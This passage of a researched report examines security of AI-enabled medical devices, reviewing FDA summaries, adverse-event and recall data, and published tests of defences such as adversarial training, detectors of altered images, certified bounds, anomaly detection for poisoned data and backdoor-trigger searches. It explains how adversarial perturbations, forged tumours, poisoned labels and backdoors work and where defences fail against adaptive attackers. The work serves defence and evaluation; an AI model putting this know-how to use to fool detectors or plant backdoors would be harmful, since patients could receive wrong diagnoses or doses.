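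Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries of AI-enabled devices to see whether manufacturers had assessed security risks. For over 65 percent of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about its method or used one that the researchers considered inadequate. These failings differ, because a manufacturer that describes a weak method has at least shown that it considered security. The judgement of inadequacy also comes from researchers who are promoting their own method and believe that existing techniques neglect the connections between devices.

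The figure covers devices authorised over many years, including some from before the FDA asked for much security evidence. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, when the FDA issued its first guidance on the subject for premarket submissions. Mentions have become more common since, so the overall percentage probably makes recent practice look worse than it is.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 device summaries from 2021 to 2025 for terms such as "robustness", "bias" and "traceability". They set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and a team of seven reviewed the other 519. They found evidence of robustness in 299 summaries and of traceability in 43. They report these counts as 57.6 and 8.3 percent of the 519, but the counts are only 27 and 4 percent of all the summaries screened.

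Even the 27 percent figure provides almost no information about attacks. Salih and colleagues accepted several kinds of evidence of robustness, including stress tests, tests with noisy or missing data, and tests on images from different equipment. They mostly found evidence of repeatability, meaning that a device gives the same answer when someone measures the same patient twice. A perfectly repeatable model can still fail under attack by giving the same wrong answer every time it receives the same altered image.

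The researchers link their robustness category to Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which names adversarial inputs and data poisoning. A hospital that saw "robustness" ticked in a survey like this might assume someone had tested the device against attacks. The search terms included neither "adversarial" nor "cybersecurity", so the study cannot show how many summaries mention such tests.

Traceability is more relevant to data poisoning, because a company that suspects poisoning needs to know who supplied and labelled each training image. Salih and colleagues counted records of where data and models came from as evidence of traceability, but most of the evidence they found was references to technical paperwork, such as version control and traceability matrices. A traceability matrix is normally a table that links each design requirement to the test that checks it. It can show that the company tested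 the software's alarm function, for example, but not who labelled a mammogram.

Reporting did not clearly improve over the five years. The share of reviewed summaries with evidence of robustness varied between about 50 and 68 percent, and later summaries were no more likely than earlier ones to cover at least three of the study's six topics.

A manufacturer may have addressed security even if the public summary omits it, because the confidential submission is far more detailed. Salih and colleagues say of their own results that missing evidence may reflect poor public reporting rather than poor practice. Manufacturers also have good reason not to publish their products' weak points.

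The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to withhold the results of adversarial tests, since a manufacturer could publish a summary that would give an attacker little help. At present, a hospital comparing two mammography programs would usually have to ask each company for its results.

### Adverse-event reports

If attacks on authorised devices harmed patients, some of the harm might appear in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and others may report problems voluntarily.

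In a study of 266 such reports, over 80 percent of the events involved problems with data acquisition. Mitra and colleagues cite this finding while arguing that false data is a serious threat, but the study offers little support for that claim. In 203 of the reports, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports. Only 15 reports described data captured with errors, and the corrective actions were often routine, such as recalibrating the device or replacing worn parts.

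In their own search, Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse events involving AI-enabled devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92 percent were malfunctions and 7.8 percent were injuries. The most common specific complaint was poor image quality (421 reports), followed by false negative results (103) and high readings (73).

An attack could produce any of these complaints. If someone removed a tumour from a scan, the report would probably describe a false negative, and a false glucose value might be recorded as a high reading. But ordinary faults routinely produce the same complaints, and the categories describe what the user saw rather than what caused it.

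Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023. The location of the event was missing from every report and the date from 32 percent, while 73 percent did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. All these gaps were larger than in reports on medical devices in general. An investigator who suspected tampering with a device at one hospital could not use these records to check whether the errors came from the same place.

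Some of the information the reports did contain was misleading. Two reports were classed as deaths, but in both cases the family member who called the company had not blamed the device. A false negative from heart-scan software was recorded as an injury linked to the device, though the manufacturer later traced it to a mistake by one of its analysts. Over 98 percent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Babic and colleagues warn against treating those devices as the most dangerous, because their makers may be more careful about reporting, and nobody knows how often each device is used.

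The last problem also makes it impossible to calculate a rate of harm. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of evidence on AI safety in health care, notes that 16 percent of the 266 reports described actual harm, but concludes that such reports do not give reliable estimates of how often harm occurs.

### Recalls and security warnings

Recalls are rarer than adverse-event reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, typically a little over a year after authorisation. The most common problems recorded for the recalled devices were in how people used them, in their software and in their output. Ren and colleagues sorted problems with an international coding system, and none of the 20 main categories they tabulate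 is specifically for security. A security problem could be filed under software or communication, where it would be hard to pick out.

One recall shows how an AI-enabled device can receive bad data without an attack. Mitra and colleagues report that some versions of the Android app for Dario's glucose monitoring system could record the same reading twice. The recall covered 126,271 units, and the company fixed the fault with a new version. Someone who saw only the duplicated readings might not have been able to tell a bug from tampering.

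Companies have also recalled devices because of security flaws. Mitra and colleagues describe two recalls of insulin pumps. One concerned a remote control accessory and affected over 90,000 users. The other covered over 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change insulin delivery. These recalls show that someone could interfere with insulin treatment without attacking a model. According to an FDA infographic, there have been 68 cybersecurity-related recalls of medical devices, and the agency has helped manage 13 cybersecurity incidents.

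The FDA also issues public warnings about security flaws. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 between June 2013 and January 2025 and rated the flaws in 17 of them as high severity. The warnings are about exploitable weaknesses, and most do not describe an intrusion.

The most recent of the 18, from 30 January 2025, warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in patient monitors sold under the names Contec and Epsimed, which display vital signs such as temperature, heartbeat and blood pressure in hospitals and homes. The FDA said it knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. The warning does not concern AI, but altered readings from a monitor could mislead AI software that uses vital signs to predict whether a patient will deteriorate.

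Other warnings concern equipment that produces or stores test results. In June 2022, the FDA warned of a flaw in Illumina's genetic sequencing instruments that could affect patients' results. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 FDA action on a flaw in GE's Centricity Universal Viewer, which doctors use to look at medical images. The flaw could expose login details and allow someone to manipulate data. Attacks such as the laboratory forgeries of CT scans and mammograms depend on access to images inside a hospital, which flaws of this type could provide.

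Known flaws are common in medical equipment generally. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products. Ready-made ways to exploit 160 of these vulnerabilities were publicly available. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* (2023) found that 42 percent of the attacks it examined could be carried out remotely and that 92 percent had low complexity, which generally means that an attack does not depend on unusual conditions. This rating covers getting into the equipment, and the attacker might still have to work out how to make a model give a particular wrong answer.

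### Whether anyone has attacked an AI device's model

None of these reports, recalls and warnings documents a deliberate attack on the model in an AI-enabled device. The FDA's web page *Cybersecurity* lists cases up to January 2025, covering devices of every kind. About these cases, the FDA says it knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents, and of no specific device in clinical use that anyone purposely targeted.

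The absence of reported attacks is only limited evidence that none have occurred, because the reporting systems are not good at detecting them. Someone has to notice that a device's output was wrong, suspect something other than an ordinary error, and still have the evidence to prove it. A hospital that stored only the altered version of a scan would have no original to compare it with.

The reporting rules are another obstacle. Companies must report malfunctions that could contribute to death or serious injury, but an AI-enabled device can give a wrong answer without malfunctioning in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues describe a device that tells a patient they have an 80 percent chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it implied a 20 percent chance of that outcome. If the device gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients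 and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but a report about one patient would not show this.

Ordinary errors could easily hide a small attack. In another invented example, a hospital's screening programme sees 50 cancers a year, and its software normally misses 10 percent of them, or five. If an attacker makes it miss two more, the total rises to seven, but chance alone would produce seven or more misses in almost one year out of four. The hospital might also take a year or more to learn about the extra two.

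Doctors may also stop relying on a badly performing device without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues point out that they have little reason to report software they find merely unhelpful. When someone does report a problem, the manufacturer may not be able to investigate it. In one case the user of a glucose meter refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another the user never replied. Investigators also need to know which version of the software was running. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates.

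These gaps mean that an attack could have happened without anyone recognising it, but they don't make one likely, because the databases would have the same gaps if no one had ever attacked an AI-enabled device. The lack of reports is weak evidence against past attacks. For example, if a security officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attack has occurred, and a 20 percent chance that the reporting system would reveal an attack if there had been one, finding no report should lower the officer's estimate to 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8 percent.

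There are also reasons to expect few attacks on models. Ransomware is already profitable, and disrupting a service may do more immediate damage than altering its results. Patel and colleagues describe a 2021 incident at Elekta, a supplier of cancer treatment technology. The loss of a cloud service interrupted radiation treatment at several health care organisations, although the treatment machines had not been compromised.

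Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a performance update every three months, covering changes in the patients a device is used on or the settings it is used in. They also suggest encouraging manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results, and to look for weaknesses with methods that include adversarial attacks. Regular performance figures could reveal a general decline in accuracy, which individual reports tend to miss, but would be less likely to reveal an attack on a few patients.

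### AI and the cost of finding weak equipment

AI has made some of the work of finding weaknesses much faster, for both manufacturers and attackers. SAMD took about three minutes to analyse IDx-DR, a job that Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate would take a person 5.5 hours. They calculated the estimate from typical times per vulnerability and did not time a person doing the whole job. The same calculation with their typical times for SAMD gives about nine minutes, which is still more than 30 times faster than their estimate for a person. SAMD used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write its scenarios, and newer models would probably do better.

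SAMD only matches a device to published flaws, but AI can also help find new ones. Patel and colleagues refer to reporting that AI had helped identify weaknesses in software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records. The weaknesses could allow unauthorised access and leave gaps in the logs of who viewed or changed a record, which someone investigating an altered record might need.

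Patel and colleagues, most of whom work for a medical cybersecurity company, also simulated attacks on a network of 100 connected health care systems. Before any defences were applied, their most capable AI-assisted attacker was 80 percent more likely to break into a given system than one without AI. They chose that number themselves and say it does not describe any particular AI system. The simulation is useful for comparing network designs, but it therefore can't show how much AI helps real attackers.

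Easier searches for vulnerabilities could help manufacturers more than attackers in one respect, because a company has the full design files for its product and can run a tool like SAMD again whenever someone publishes a new flaw, while an outsider has to work from incomplete documents. Flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, and 14 of the 36 relevant vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed for the five devices had no patch yet.

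## Tests of the defences that regulators name

Hospitals cannot patch every weak point in their equipment, so device makers also need defences that work after an attacker has reached the images or the training data. The FDA suggests several in its January 2025 draft guidance. Researchers have tested adversarial training and detectors of altered images on medical data. Support for most of the other controls comes from reasoning about how they work or from experience outside medicine. NIST warns that developers have no foolproof defence.

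### Adversarial training

Ordinary training makes a model's average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over the model's parameters: average of [maximum over d of L(f(x + d), y)]

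Here x is a training image, y its correct label and d the attacker's change. For each batch of images, the software attacks the current model with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps per image, training takes about ten times as much computation, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026).

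The simple linear model with 50,000 weights of plus or minus 0.005 shows why this can reduce clean accuracy. The absolute values of its weights add up to 250, so the worst change of 0.01 per pixel lowers its score by 0.01 times 250, or 2.5. Training can reduce this drop only by shrinking weights. The model then loses many clues that are weak individually but useful together on ordinary images.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical models use clues of this kind. They altered each training image slightly so that a model mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A specialist would think the images were mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images still scored 59 percent on unaltered tissue slides (guessing would give 11 percent) and 82 percent on unaltered chest X-rays (guessing would give 50 percent). It must have learned from patterns that people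 cannot see, because nothing else linked the images to their labels.

They then used adversarial training on five sets of medical images, with changes of up to 4/255 (about 0.016) per pixel. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Images | Adversarially trained model, clean images | Same model, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
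| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| CT slices of organs | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The ordinary models scored almost zero under the same attack. On clean images they outscored the adversarially trained models by 2 to 12 points, scoring 88.6 percent on the tissue slides and 82.9 percent on the retinal scans. All the images were 32 pixels wide, so the figures may differ for full-size scans.

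Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. On the tissue slides, it lowered accuracy by about 12.5 points on clean images and raised it by about 57.5 points on attacked ones. Average accuracy would therefore improve only if attackers altered more than about 18 percent of the images, far more than any hospital is likely to face. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker may choose the most harmful ones.

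Adversarial training can also make models more accurate on poor-quality images. When Mouton and colleagues tested the models on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults, adversarial training improved accuracy on four of the five image types. On retinal scans, accuracy was 60.9 percent with adversarial training and 27.7 percent without it. A company might therefore want adversarial training for models used in hospitals with varied equipment, although training on blurred and noisy images might achieve much of the same benefit more cheaply.

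The loss of clean accuracy varies by task. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports gains under attack of more than 60 points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on retinal scans, with lower clean accuracy on all three. In *RobMedNAS*, which covers models that generate medical images, adversarial training raised the overlap between generated and correct bone regions by about 0.2 under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered it by nearly 0.01 on clean data. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, describes the loss as intrinsic to robust training and cites a fall from 75.8 to 65.8 percent on a standard set of photographs.

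Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, however, found no loss of clean accuracy on chest X-rays and some loss on ultrasound. Adversarial training gave little protection on mammograms, where accuracy under attack was mostly no more than 5 points above the ordinary model's. They suspect that large mammograms are harder to attack. Another possible reason is that they trained the mammography model against much weaker attacks, with a limit of 0.15 compared with 2 for the X-rays.

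A robustness score means little unless the company also states how large the attacker's changes were. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one model correctly classified 92 percent of unaltered small, non-medical photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80 percent with changes of 2/255 per pixel, 67 percent with 4/255 and 43 percent with 8/255.

None of these tests covers a forged tumour, which is a large change in one place. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) suggests testing medical models against generated, clinically plausible changes as well as the usual pixel-level attacks.

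### Fuzz testing and input checks

Fuzz testing, one of the two minimum tests in the draft, mostly uses malformed files. Suppose a tester also sent the software valid mammograms with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.01. In the linear model, each change would move the score by 0.00005, but most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by 0.00005 × √50,000, or about 0.011, compared with 2.5 for a calculated attack.

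Running more random tests would not help much. For example, a borderline mammogram might score 0.1, which the software flags because the score is above 0. To push the score below 0, the random changes would have to add up to about nine times their typical total, which would happen about twice in 10 billion billion attempts. An attacker could do it by changing each pixel by just 0.0004.

Input checks are more useful for sensor readings than for images. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe any quality control they apply to input data. An insulin app could reject readings that fall outside a plausible range or change too fast. Suppose it rejects any change of more than 4 milligrams per decilitre per minute. It would reject a false jump from 110 to 170 in five minutes, which is 12 per minute. But it would accept a false rise of 1 per minute, so an attacker could still reach 170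 in an hour.

The check would at least give the patient an hour to notice something wrong or test their blood with a separate meter. But if the limit were too strict, the app would reject genuine readings when the patient's glucose was changing quickly, which is when they most need advice.

### Detectors of altered images

A detector tries to recognise an adversarial input before anyone sees the diagnostic model's answer. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that simple detectors scored over 98 percent on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They explained that attacks tend to alter wide areas outside the diseased region, which leaves a distinctive pattern inside the diagnostic model.

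*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks that examined the whole image, and three were simpler statistical methods that used features extracted by a neural network. The researchers trained each detector on both clean and attacked images. The table shows how often each correctly labelled new images as clean or attacked when the attack changed pixels by at most 0.004. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50 percent.

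| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (neural network) | 99.2% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| DenseNet (neural network) | 98.4% | 98.7% | 75.8% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Random forest | 81.2% | 61.7% | 70.9% |

The results are for the basic iterative method, which is related to projected gradient descent. The researchers used the same attack to train the detectors. No detector was best on every type of image, and all of them did worse as the changes to the images became smaller. Joel and colleagues point out that smaller changes also do less damage to the diagnostic model's performance, but an attacker who targets a borderline case may need only a very small change.

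The researchers also compared detection with adversarial training. Without any defence, the diagnostic models were right about 50 percent of the time on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images.

| Defence | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Combining adversarial training with the detector worked best only for CT. The comparison also somewhat favours the detector, because the researchers left correctly rejected images out of its score, while an adversarially trained model must classify every image. In a hospital, patients whose images were rejected would still need a diagnosis, so someone would have to read or repeat their scans.

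Joel and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses changes that fool both it and the diagnostic model. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) tested such an attacker against four earlier detectors on retinal photographs. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10 percent of clean images, the detectors caught between 0 and 44 percent of the attacks. Yao and colleagues' own defence caught all of them, and it also did well when the attacker knew its parameters. The result is promising, but Yao and colleagues designed both the defence and the test, and the earlier detectors had also looked strong until someone attacked them in a new way.

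*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a check that needs no extra model. The software adds a little random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the diagnostic model's answer. It flags the image if that median is more than twice the standard deviation seen with clean images. Noise should disrupt a carefully calculated attack but hardly affect a clean image. In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the check flagged an average of 94.8 percent of successful attacks and 3.0 percent of clean images.

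If a hospital reads 10,000 images a year and an attacker alters ten, the check would flag nine or ten of those and about 300 unaltered images. Roughly 3 percent of the alerts would be correct, and staff might soon start to ignore them.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that attacks that survive noise are difficult to create, but they did not test this. Their repeated attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so many of the altered images were probably just past the threshold, where a little noise can push them back. Han and colleagues' heart-recording experiment gives reason to doubt the claim, because the model misread an altered recording all 1,000 times they added fresh noise to it. The check may therefore stop an attacker who uses a standard method, but a manufacturer should not assume that it will stop one who knows about the check.

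### Certified bounds

Defences that pass today's tests may fail against a new attack. A certified bound avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image. The FDA draft does not mention certified bounds, though they would give reviewers a number they could compare.

In the linear model, changing each pixel by up to e can lower the score by at most 250 × e. This proves that a mammogram with a score of 2 stays above 0 under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.008.

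Neural networks are harder to analyse, and one common solution is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a share p of the votes in the long run, the result cannot change unless the attacker's total change is larger than:

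R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R limits the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The guarantee covers very little change in a large image. An attacker who changes all 50,000 pixels by 0.01 makes a total change of 2.24, well outside the guarantee. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers about 0.0026 per pixel. For a mammogram of 1,728 × 1,408 pixels, it would cover about 0.0004. More noise would raise the limit but make the images harder to read. The vote also takes a lot of computation. To be 99.9 percent sure that p is at least 0.99, the software needs about 690 copies, and all of them must give the same answer.

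Researchers have tried the voting part on medical images. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes MedRDF, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and reports a confidence measure for the result. MedRDF improved robustness on COVID-19 and skin images without any retraining. A certified bound still does not show that the model's original answer was right, and it does not cover forged tissue.

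### Hashes, provenance records and signed models

Hashes reliably detect changes to stored images with little computation, but the company has to keep them where an intruder cannot edit them. Otherwise, the intruder could change an image and replace its hash.

Hashes don't help against data poisoned at the source. If scanners signed each image at capture, the company could detect changes made between the scanner and its own servers. The signatures would not reveal false labels, and many hospitals have older scanners that don't sign images.

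Provenance records show where each image came from, who labelled it and which model versions used it. They do not detect poisoning either, but a company that has found tampered images can use them to identify every affected version and retrain it. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers that use a pretrained model to name the dataset it was trained on and explain how they obtained the model. A reviewer can start checking the model from this information, although the supplier's account may be incomplete.

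A signature on the model file protects against tampering after signing but not against poisoned training data. The manufacturer can also use a hash to confirm that the released model is the one it tested. The FDA asks manufacturers to report any differences between the tested and released versions, mainly to make sure that nobody has adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

### Looking for poisoned data and false statements

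The draft suggests cleaning the training data and looking for anomalies. Cleaning the labels is slow but can make a large difference. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement among radiologists rose from 41.8 percent after their first independent readings to 96.8 percent after they discussed and resolved their differences. False labels are easier to spot when honest readers agree. However, the study did not include an attacker, and a panel that checks only the diagnosis may miss a faint trigger.

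Automatic methods look for images that affect the model in an unusual way. One approach compares the model's internal responses to all the images with the same label. If the model recognises most mammograms labelled "normal" by their tissue but the poisoned ones by a trigger, its responses may form two separate groups. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on ordinary photographs.

People would still need to check the images that even a good anomaly detector flags. Suppose it catches 90 percent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 3 percent of clean ones. In a set of 20,000 mammograms with 250 poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned images and about 590 clean ones, and miss 25 poisoned images. Nobody knows whether 25 would be enough to plant a backdoor in a mammography model. The company could not safely delete everything the detector flagged, because the clean images among them might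 show rare cancers or come from a hospital with unusual equipment. Kulkarni and colleagues note that models can tell which site an image came from even after careful processing to remove differences between sites.

Another method checks the finished model for a backdoor by looking for one small pattern that makes it give the same answer for many different images. Finding such a pattern does not prove tampering, because adversarial patches can also make clean models give wrong answers. The US research programme TrojAI supported work on detecting backdoors, mostly outside medicine.

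The FDA also lists adversarial training as a defence against poisoning, but it probably would not help against false labels. The training changes the image and keeps the label, so the model also learns the attacker's label for every altered copy. Adversarial training might weaken a backdoor that depends on a very faint trigger.

For text, a program can check a model's output as well as its training data. The screening program that Alber and colleagues tested caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. It breaks a model's answer into claims, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and looks for each one in a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the links between them. The check works the same way whether a false claim came from poisoned data, prompt injection or an honest error.

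This kind of screening needs a complete and up-to-date database, or it will flag true statements. It also works better for general claims than for statements about one patient. If a poisoned model generates a false report that a woman's mammogram is normal, no medical database can reveal the error, because checking the report requires someone to look at the image.

### Differential privacy

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as a model that misses a particular woman's cancer, by at most exp(ε). A smaller ε means stronger protection. For ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7.

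The limit compounds when an attacker adds several records. With k poisoned records, the probability can grow by a factor of up to:

exp(k × ε)

For ε = 1 and k = 10, this factor is about 22,000. If honest training had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful model, the guarantee would allow an attacker to raise it to 22 percent. If the original chance were 1 in 10,000, the guarantee would be meaningless because the limit would exceed 100 percent. Keeping the factor below 2 against 250 poisoned images would require an ε under 0.003, which would usually mean adding so much noise that the model learned very little.

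These are worst-case limits. The real effect of ten poisoned images may be much smaller, because the usual training method caps the influence of each image at every step and adds noise. But the cap applies equally to genuine images, so a model that cannot learn much from ten poisoned mammograms will also struggle to learn from ten examples of a rare cancer.

A company could instead apply the limit to each hospital. All 250 images from one dishonest hospital would then count as a single contribution, and for ε = 1 the factor would be 2.7. This fits the threat of a dishonest hospital much better but requires far more noise, because the model can learn almost nothing that depends on any one hospital. With 20 hospitals, that noise would probably ruin the model's accuracy, although the approach might be practical for a network of thousands of clinics or phones.

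### Secure computation and watermarking

Secure multi-party computation does not stop a participant from contributing false data. For example, a hospital that wants to contribute the number 7 to a total can split it into 12, −9 and 4 and send each part to a different server. No server learns the 7, but together they can calculate the correct total. If the hospital lies and contributes 70, the servers will include the false number in the total.

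Including the technique in the FDA's list is still defensible. More hospitals may take part if they do not have to share patients' images, which would reduce the influence of each dishonest hospital. Some versions can also detect a participant who departs from the agreed calculation, or check that each contribution is within set limits without revealing the contribution. An attacker who cannot see the other hospitals' images will also have more difficulty designing poison that blends in.

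Watermarking might contribute to safety by helping a company trace a stolen copy of its model, but by then the thief may already have used the copy to develop adversarial inputs. A fragile watermark is more relevant because it stops working if someone alters the model, which reveals the change. A hash detects changes more simply when the company can inspect the model file. A fragile watermark could be useful if the model runs on another company's server and the device maker can only query it.

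### Monitoring devices in use

Monitoring can reveal a slow attack if the company compares the results with a fixed standard. Suppose the mammography company checks 200 confirmed cancers each quarter. Its software normally finds 90 percent of them, and the company investigates if the figure falls below 85 percent. Without an attack, chance would cause an alarm in about one quarter in 100. If an attacker lowered the true rate by one percentage point each quarter, the software would be finding 86 percent after a year, and there would be a roughly even chance that an alarm had occurred by then.

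The company also has to wait, sometimes for a year or more, to learn which women had cancer. The FDA notes in its draft that users are less likely to notice a change in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process, or when it makes predictions that a different clinician later follows up.

Attacks on a few patients are much harder to detect. In the earlier example of 20 altered reports among 100,000, clinicians would have to review about 14,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Breaking results down by group can help if the attack is concentrated in particular groups. The FDA recommends that validation studies report performance by hospital, type of equipment and patient characteristics, and a company could continue this after release. But if it tracked 50 groups, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per quarter, it would have about a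 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm every quarter.

### Human review, fallback and rollback

Independent reading by a clinician is a good defence against invisible changes but a weak one against forged images, as the experiments with mammograms and CT scans showed. It also takes time, which reduces the savings that led the hospital to buy the software.

Manufacturers could test human review before release by adding some altered images to reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. The FDA says these studies are usually the main evidence for devices that help doctors interpret images. The results would show how often clinicians correct the software's mistakes and how often they follow them, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

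When a detector or monitoring system raises an alarm, the device needs a safe fallback. Mammography software could withhold its result and send the scan to a radiologist. An insulin app could stop recommending doses and tell the patient to follow the plan agreed with their doctor. People must be able to carry out the fallback, since a hospital that has cut its reading staff may be unable to handle hundreds of extra scans. An attacker could also trigger alarms to cause delays.

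Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. It is quick if the company has kept signed copies, and it works well when someone has replaced a file or the latest retraining went wrong. It helps less if poisoned images entered the training data several versions ago. The company then needs provenance records to find the last clean version, which may perform worse on current patients and equipment. The device should accept an older version only with the manufacturer's authorisation, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known weakness.

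### Which defences have been tested against which attacks

In the table, "reasoning only" marks entries that rest on a calculation or on how the control works, without an experiment behind them.

| Attack | Defence | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible change to an image | Adversarial training | Tested on medical models | Often lowers clean accuracy; protects only against changes up to a certain size |
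| Invisible change to an image | Detector | Tested on medical models | Several detectors failed against attackers who knew about them |
| Invisible change to an image | Majority vote over noisy copies | Tested on medical models | Needs many runs of the model |
| Invisible change to an image | Certified bound | Tested elsewhere | Covers only tiny changes in large images |
| Invisible change to an image | Fuzz testing | Reasoning only | Random changes almost never match a calculated attack |
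| Forged or removed tumour | Human review | Tested on medical images | Radiologists miss many forgeries |
| Forged or removed tumour | Signature added by the scanner | Tested elsewhere | Older scanners may not support it |
| False sensor reading | Limits on values and rates of change | Reasoning only | A slow change within the normal range passes |
| Training data poisoned at the source | Expert review of labels | Tested on medical images for honest errors | Expensive; may miss a trigger |
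| Training data poisoned at the source | Anomaly detection | Tested elsewhere | May flag rare but genuine cases |
| Training data poisoned at the source | Differential privacy | Tested elsewhere | Guarantees little against more than a few records |
| Training data poisoned at the source | Secure multi-party computation | Reasoning only | Hides false data as well as genuine data |
| Training data altered in storage | Hashes | Tested elsewhere | The attacker must not be able to replace the hashes |
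| Backdoor in a finished model | Search for a trigger | Tested elsewhere | Clean models can also react to small patterns |
| Replaced or edited model file | Digital signature | Tested elsewhere | Does not show that the training data were clean |
| Stolen model | Watermarking | Tested elsewhere | Helps prove ownership but does not stop attacks |
| False medical claims in generated text | Knowledge-graph screening | Tested on medical models | Cannot check statements about an individual patient |
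| Slow loss of accuracy | Monitoring against a fixed standard | Reasoning only | Confirmed diagnoses arrive late |
| Attack on a few patients | Review of random outputs | Reasoning only | Needs a very large sample |
| Attack discovered after release | Fallback and rollback | Reasoning only | Earlier versions may also be compromised |
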